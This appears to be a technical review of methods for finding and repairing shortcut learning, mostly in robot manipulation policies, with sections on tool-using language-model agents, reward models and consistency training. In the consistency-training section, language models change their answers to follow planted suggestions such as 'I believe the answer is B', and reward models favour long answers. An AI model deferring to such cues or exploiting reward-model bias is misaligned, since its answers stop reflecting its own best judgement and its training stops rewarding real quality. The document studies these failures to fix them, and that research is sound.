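A correct answer earns 1 if the model makes no unnecessary tool calls and 0.5 if it makes one. If it makes two, a correct answer earns no more than a wrong answer given without using a tool.

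A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call is necessary, given the question, the tool's name and the agent's input to the tool. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without the tool. Using a tool for trivial arithmetic or to double-check an answer counts as needless. The developer therefore does not have to know which tag triggers the shortcut.

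With this reward, the agent trained on the web-index tag searched on 0.2% of tagged school mathematics problems, down from 40.1%. On the harder DeepMath questions, the rate fell from 22.6% to zero. Accuracy on tagged questions rose from 83.0% to 92.8% for school mathematics and from 53.4% to 55.2% for DeepMath. The cue effects for the answer tags and the bracketed word "reference" also fell to about zero.

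These tests cover only mathematics questions, for which the agent never needed to search, so an agent that had stopped searching would have scored just as well. A fuller test would also check whether the agent still searches when a factual question requires it. Each result comes from a single training run.

The method also replaces one source of error with another. A competent model may be able to do a calculation without Python when a smaller agent cannot, so the penalty would discourage a useful call. If the judge sees the tag as part of the question, the tag could also influence its verdict. Checking for these errors would require comparing a sample of the judge's decisions with human judgements, including on questions where the cue suggests the wrong tool.

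### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025, changes what the network learns by requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. The developer leaves the request out at run time. For the tool-using agent, the request might be to search the web whenever a question contains answer tags.

The reasoning resembles the account of blocking. If the added sentence already makes the agent search when it sees the tags, the agent's behaviour fits the training data without any change to its weights, so training does less to make that response a default. Once the sentence is removed, the agent should respond to the tags less than it would after ordinary training.

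The developer has to know the cue, or at least be able to describe the behaviour. The explanation suggests two ways the method could fail. If the model doesn't follow the added sentence before training, an error remains and the model can still learn the shortcut. If the model learns to produce the behaviour only when asked, a similar request at run time could bring it back. Tests of an inoculated agent should therefore include prompts that resemble the original sentence as well as prompts that omit it.

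### Guidance at run time

The remaining methods leave the trained policy's weights alone. Counterfactual action guidance, from Fang and colleagues, computes two actions for the same image, one with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a(guided) = a(image) + ω [a(image and instruction) − a(image)].

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy. Larger values give the instruction more influence.

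Suppose a single number sets the direction of the arm, with negative values leading to the tissue bag on the left and positive values to the snack bag on the right. The policy outputs −8 without an instruction and −2 when told to take the snack bag. The instruction moves the action 6 units to the right, but the arm still goes to the tissue bag. Multiplying this shift by ω = 2 gives −8 + 2 × 6 = +4, so the arm goes to the snack bag. With ω = 5, the result would be +22, far beyond any movement the robot has practised. If the instruction had no effect, both outputs would be −8 and no value of ω would help.

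The developer doesn't need to know the cue or the groups. In the simplest version, the second prediction comes from the same policy run without an instruction. Because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, Fang and colleagues also trained a separate policy on images alone to make the second prediction. The table shows averages for the new requests in LIBERO-CF.

| Policy | Measure | No guidance | Instruction removed | Separate image-only policy |
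|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Touched the requested object | 4.7% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Completed the request | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| π0 | Touched the requested object | 28.8% | 31.9% | 37.3% |
| π0 | Completed the request | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| π0.5 | Touched the requested object | 30.8% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| π0.5 | Completed the request | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT responded least to its instructions and, as the formula would suggest, improved least at touching the requested object, although π0 improved least at completing requests. With the separate policy, the share of episodes in which π0.5 completed the scene's usual task fell by 24.7 percentage points, from 60.9% to 36.2%, but success on the requested task rose by only 8.5 points. Guidance was much better at interrupting the old behaviour than at producing the new one. On real robots, the version with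 the separate policy raised success by an average of 17.2 points.

PerturBot's experiments included a form of run-time guidance for comparison. The guidance reduced choices of the distractor from 68% to 48% and empty lifts from 82% to 62%, but overall success rose only from 42% to 46%.

### When the instruction carries the shortcut

Amplifying the instruction, as counterfactual action guidance does, makes sense if the shortcut comes from the image. But π0.5 often maps an object's name to the place where that object stood in training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether guidance would make this error worse by moving the alphabet soup and putting the butter in the soup's old place. The ordinary policy reached the soup in 21 of 50 episodes. With guidance, it reached the soup in only 5 and mostly closed its gripper on the butter.

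In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action by two routes. The image tokens can read the instruction and the action tokens then read the image, or the action tokens can read the instruction directly. With both routes open, the policy reached a moved object in 29 of 200 episodes by a strict count. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route increased it to 64. The route through the image was guiding the arm to the object, and the direct route was pulling it back to the object's remembered location. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

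Their method, pathway-separated guidance, strengthens one route and suppresses the other. π0.5 builds each movement from random noise through a series of small corrections, and v is the correction it proposes at a given step. The program computes v three times: normally, with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the object names, and with the action tokens unable to read the instruction. The effects of the two routes are

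v(grounding) = v − v(names hidden from the image)

v(direct) = v − v(instruction hidden from the action),

and the robot uses

v(guided) = v + 5 v(grounding) − v(direct).

Suppose a positive output moves the arm toward the object's new place and a negative output moves it toward the old one. Without an instruction, the policy would output 0. The route through the image adds +1 and the direct route adds −4, so the ordinary output is −3 and the arm goes to the old place. Ordinary guidance with ω = 1.5 gives 0 + 1.5 × (−3) = −4.5, which is further in the wrong direction. Separating the routes gives −3 + 5 × 1 − (−4) = +6, so the arm goes to the new place.

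| π0.5 with | Success on original tasks | Reached moved objects | Reached newly requested objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.7% | 62.6% | 44.6% |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 87.7% | 61.1% | 47.7% |
| Pathway-separated guidance | 95.2% | 76.5% | 50.4% |

The largest gain was on LIBERO-Object, where the robot reached 52.6% of moved objects, up from 22.0%, and completed 40.8% of the tasks, up from 16.6%. When the moved object was the milk, the ordinary policy did not reach it in any of the 50 episodes, while the guided policy reached it in 46. On three parts of LIBERO-CF, where the scene stayed the same and the request changed, the two kinds of guidance completed about the same share of requests, 17.9% and 18.2%. The advantage of separating the routes therefore depends on which shortcut causes the error.

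Zhang and colleagues tuned the strengths of the two corrections on 11 development tasks, and the final tests included the starting states they had used for tuning. The method needs no labels or object positions, but it does need an earlier diagnosis, access to the network's internal connections, and two extra evaluations of the action expert at every step. In π0, neither block produced any reaches to moved objects, so that policy had no useful visual signal to strengthen.

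The same limit appeared within π0.5. Its attention for the words "BBQ sauce" was only weakly concentrated on the bottle they named, and neither correction helped the robot reach it. With pathway-separated guidance, the robot reached 50% of the LIBERO-Goal objects that had moved more than 30 cm, up from 24%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the policy's own visual signal with a push in the true direction of the object, the share rose to 81%. So in many of the remaining failures, the robot could make the movement but lacked a strong enough signal of where to go.

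## Judging whether a repair has worked

A developer judging a repair should first check that the network does what the instruction asks in crossed cases and still succeeds on the pairings from training. The shortcut rate alone is not enough, because a robot that never moved would have a rate of zero. Before any repair, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero in Gerigk and colleagues' crossed camera tests, but it completed the requested task in only 10% of them. A developer who tracked only the shortcut rate would have missed both this failure and the improvement after task scrubbing.

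*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly argues that the usual tests across shortcut research mainly confirm that a model avoids certain known shortcuts, which does not establish that it uses the relevant features.

### How many trials are enough?

Seeing no shortcuts in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose the true shortcut rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no shortcuts in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

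(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a repaired model takes no shortcuts in 40 trials, its true shortcut rate could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence, since 0.05^(1/40) is about 0.928. With 20 trials, the bound is 13.9%. A developer who wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs 299 trials without a shortcut. For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of trials.

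Gerigk and colleagues ran 40 crossed trials per condition on a real robot. When cup colour was the only cue, SmolVLA took the shortcut in none of the trials before scrubbing and in one afterwards. The upper bounds on the shortcut rate are 7.2% and 11.3%, so this difference is no evidence that scrubbing made the robot worse.

These bounds apply only to the network the developer tested. In simulation, three scrubbed π0 networks took no shortcuts in a total of 240 crossed episodes, which puts the bound for those three at about 1.2%. But they provide only three observations of how often a new training run would produce a network with the shortcut, and with n = 3 the same formula gives a bound of 63%. A new run could realistically produce such a network, since one of the three scrubbed π0.5 networks kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.

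### Tuning on the crossed test

Gerigk and colleagues had no other criterion available, so they chose the strength of the scrubbing by its crossed results. Choosing a setting this way can make a method look better than it is. Suppose six settings all have a true crossed success rate of 50%, and a developer tests each in 80 trials. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points, so the best of the six will score about 57% on average. Variation between training runs can add much more. Scrubbed π0's crossed success had a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs.

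Training new networks with the chosen setting removes most of this inflation, and Gerigk and colleagues reported averages over three runs. But the setting may still suit only the cue that the developer used to choose it. A better test is to choose the setting with one cue and evaluate it with another. Gerigk and colleagues came close to this in their real-robot experiments, where they reused the strengths chosen for the simulated camera cue on cup-colour and background cues. A setting may not always transfer so well. For the background cue in RoboTwin, they chose a strength of 0.175 for SmolVLA-V1, compared with 1 for the camera cue.

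### Removing one cue can expose another

A crossed test covers only the cues that the tester varies, and a repair aimed at one cue can increase the errors caused by another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture also has a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, each of these cues matched the type of car 95% of the time.

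The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost when one or both cues did not match the car. Group DRO received labels for one cue or for both.

| Training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
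| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a mismatched object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a mismatched background. The largest increase, to 3.9 times the original loss, came from a method that balances the data by discarding pictures. A reader who looked only at the last column would have missed the problem, because accuracy in the hardest cases improved each time.

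Li and colleagues describe the network as relying more on the remaining cue, but its reliance on that cue may not have changed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which each feature adds to the score for the right answer when it favours that answer and subtracts from it when it favours the wrong one. Suppose a robot's instruction has a strength of 1, and the camera angle and background have strengths of 2 each. When only the background is misleading, the score is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the robot does the right task. If a repair removes the influence of the camera angle, the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the robot does the wrong task. The background is as strong as before, but the camera angle no longer offsets it. When both cues are misleading, the repair raises the score from −3 to −1, so the worst case improves even though the robot still fails.

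Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs that contained two cues, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. It raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%.

Testing cues one at a time can also miss them. When Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight redundant cues, changing any one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five training runs, whereas a test that measured changes in the network's confidence found all eight. A tester working with a robot could look for small changes in its planned movement as well as changes in which object it takes.

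A similar problem arises with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that attempts to stop reward models from favouring long answers can make them prefer short wrong answers to correct ones. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one such bias can redirect training towards others. It also cites two corrections for length that more than doubled failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Length was a useful signal in those cases, and the corrections had removed it.

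### When the cue is sometimes right

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* tests for this kind of overcorrection. Consistency training teaches a language model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B". The researchers compared four versions, which match the model's output, internal activations, attention patterns, or how often it gives the suggested answer. They applied each version to Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,213 multiple-choice questions with the cue always at the start of the prompt.

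One study judged repairs by two rates. Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong suggestion changes an answer the model gets right without it. Helpful-cue following is how often a correct suggestion fixes an answer the model otherwise gets wrong. The study counted a repair as selective if it lowered harmful-cue following by at least 5 percentage points and lowered helpful-cue following by no more than half as much.

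The first column of figures in the table comes from a general test set. The others come from a second test of 400 questions, each asked with six wordings of the cue in four positions.

| Model and method | Harmful-cue following, before → after | Fall in harmful-cue following | Fall in helpful-cue following | Harmful-cue following removed, cue at start | Removed, cue at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
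| Gemma, output | 49.0% → 11.6% | 30.4 points | 38.4 points | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, activations | 49.0% → 24.1% | 25.2 | 30.9 | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, attention | 49.0% → 25.7% | 21.2 | 28.0 | 91.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, answer rate | 49.0% → 9.1% | 37.7 | 41.6 | 92.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama, output | 55.5% → 35.0% | 4.1 | 14.6 | 72.0% | −20.7% |
| Llama, activations | 55.5% → 23.6% | 18.6 | 24.7 | 92.5% | 7.1% |
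| Llama, attention | 55.5% → 27.4% | 17.1 | 23.2 | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama, answer rate | 55.5% → 4.2% | 38.0 | 47.3 | 97.3% | 61.5% |

Every method made the models follow harmful cues less often, but also made them follow helpful cues less often. The drop was larger for helpful cues, although the two were measured on different questions. The researchers therefore also gave each model correct and wrong suggestions on the same questions, all of which it got wrong without help. Activation matching reduced how often Llama followed correct suggestions from 66% to 18%, and wrong ones from 57% to 15%. Across all methods and both models, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points. These comparisons were exploratory, but the researchers had predicted in advance that every method would make the models follow helpful cues less often.

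The repair's effect also depended on where the cue appeared. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, most methods did little to reduce the following of harmful cues, and output matching made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before. Varying the suggestion's position during training extended the effect of output matching to the end of the prompt in both models, but did not make the method selective.

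One of the better results was partly due to the model's preference for option D. Gemma trained by answer rate chose D for 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will appear to resist suggestions of A, B or C. The apparent reduction in following cues placed just after the options was 54%, but a stricter count that corrected for this preference gave 18%.

Selectivity in this sense is a demanding standard. The suggestion in the training data was correct for only 239 of the 1,213 questions, or about 20%, which is no better than a random guess among four or five options, so ignoring it was reasonable. A model that can't answer a question also can't tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one without some information about the source. A fairer test would state how reliable the source is, as Ravikiran and Vohra did, and check whether the model follows reliable sources more often.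 Still, using the correct answers to choose the training targets did not make output matching selective. With that change, Gemma's helpful-cue following fell by 24.3 points and its harmful-cue following by 22.9.

### When success rises and the shortcut remains

For a robot, selectivity means ignoring a distractor but responding when the target moves. Liu and colleagues, who developed PerturBot, propose GroundFscore to measure both. They start with a recorded observation and make two kinds of edit. One kind, such as adding an object away from the robot's path, should leave its action unchanged. The other, such as moving the target or naming a different object, should change the action by a known amount. They get that amount by comparing two expert recordings that start from the same state.

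Let R be the average change in the predicted action when it should stay the same, divided by the size of the correct action. Let S be the share of the required change that the policy makes when its action should change. Both run from 0 to 1, and

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

Suppose the correct action is a 10 cm movement and a distractor shifts it by 2 cm, so R = 0.2. If moving the target should shift the action by 6 cm but shifts it by only 3 cm, then S = 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62. A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero.

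Liu and colleagues calculated the score on 100 held-out observations, separately for visual, language and movement shortcuts, and averaged the three. The next table shows what happened when they increased the number of demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 without adding training steps.

| Measure | Ordinary training | PerturBot |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 30% → 48% | 48% → 96% |
| Average GroundFscore | 0.21 → 0.25 | 0.36 → 0.66 |
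| Chose the distractor | 74% → 66% | 38% → 14% |
| Lifted after an empty grasp | 86% → 80% | 46% → 18% |

Ordinary training on additional demonstrations raised success by 18 points, but both shortcuts remained common. Removing the wrist camera lowered the visual score from 0.28 to 0.16, which shows that it was a bad repair. In a separate test, the robot selected the requested object in 48% of trials without the camera, compared with 88% with it.

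Liu and colleagues compared GroundFscore with the failures of 36 trained networks in real robot trials designed to trigger shortcuts. The rank correlation between the score and avoiding these failures was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. This supports using GroundFscore to decide which networks to test further, but the score can't replace the robot trials. The tester still has to know which cues to edit, and some of the test edits resemble the distractors that PerturBot adds during training, which may raise PerturBot's visual score.

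### Does the cue have to disappear from the network?

A repaired network may still encode the cue, as the scrubbed policies did. Gerigk and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if later layers let the instruction determine the task. Erasing a cue can also remove information the robot needs. For example, the camera angle should not determine which bag the robot takes, but the robot needs to account for it to reach either bag.

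In Alavi's experiments, reducing the influence of spurious cues was enough when the network already represented the animals well. On the bird photographs, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% achieved by retraining the whole network. The earlier layers already encoded the bird well enough, but the last layer had given too much weight to the cues. The same method reached only 19.0% on a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. That network had never learned to represent the animals properly, so it had little else to rely on once the cues had less influence.

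The argument for erasing a cue is that the network could start relying on it again if it still encodes it. The consistency-training researchers examined a small group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry suggestions to the answer. After training, resetting these heads to the values they take when the cue is absent corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had therefore weakened the effect of this pathway, but the network still used it.

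The researchers then trained the repaired models further on harmless instruction data. All of them began to follow wrong suggestions more often, but so did the original models given the same training. When the researchers subtracted the original models' increase, the relapse in Gemma was within the variation between training runs. The largest estimate for Llama was 16% of the original improvement, with an interval that included zero. These results don't establish that leaving the pathway in place makes a repair less durable.

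Erasure is also hard to confirm, because one classifier may miss information that another can recover, as happened with scrubbing. Whether the cue still controls the model's behaviour is a more practical standard, provided that developers test the cue in different positions and repeat the crossed tests after any further training.

### The checks applied to one repair

One of the best published results comes from the scrubbed SmolVLA-V1 on Gerigk and colleagues' real robot. The robot had to place a cup on the left or the right, as instructed. In training, every "left" task had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and every "right" task had a green cup and no towel.

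| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot do the requested task in crossed cases? | Success rose from 0% to 100% in 40 trials | Passed |
| Can it still do the trained pairings? | Success went from 100% to 97.5%, a difference of one trial in 40 | Passed |
| How high could the shortcut rate still be? | No shortcuts in 40 trials | Up to 7.2% for this network |
| Would another training run give the same result? | One trained network | Not tested |
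| Did tuning flatter the result? | The scrubbing strength came from the simulated camera cue | Passed |
| Could the robot rely on another cue? | Cup colour and background were the only cues in the test | Partly tested |
| Does it still use informative context? | It could find and place the cup, but no instruction depended on the cup's colour | Partly tested |
| Does its action change when, and only when, it should? | No score based on paired edits, such as GroundFscore | Not tested |
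| Does the repair survive further training? | No later tests | Not tested |

Repeating the training with several new seeds would be the most useful next step, since a π0.5 network kept its shortcut in simulation. To test whether the robot can still use colour when it matters, the researchers could put both cups on the table and ask for the green one.
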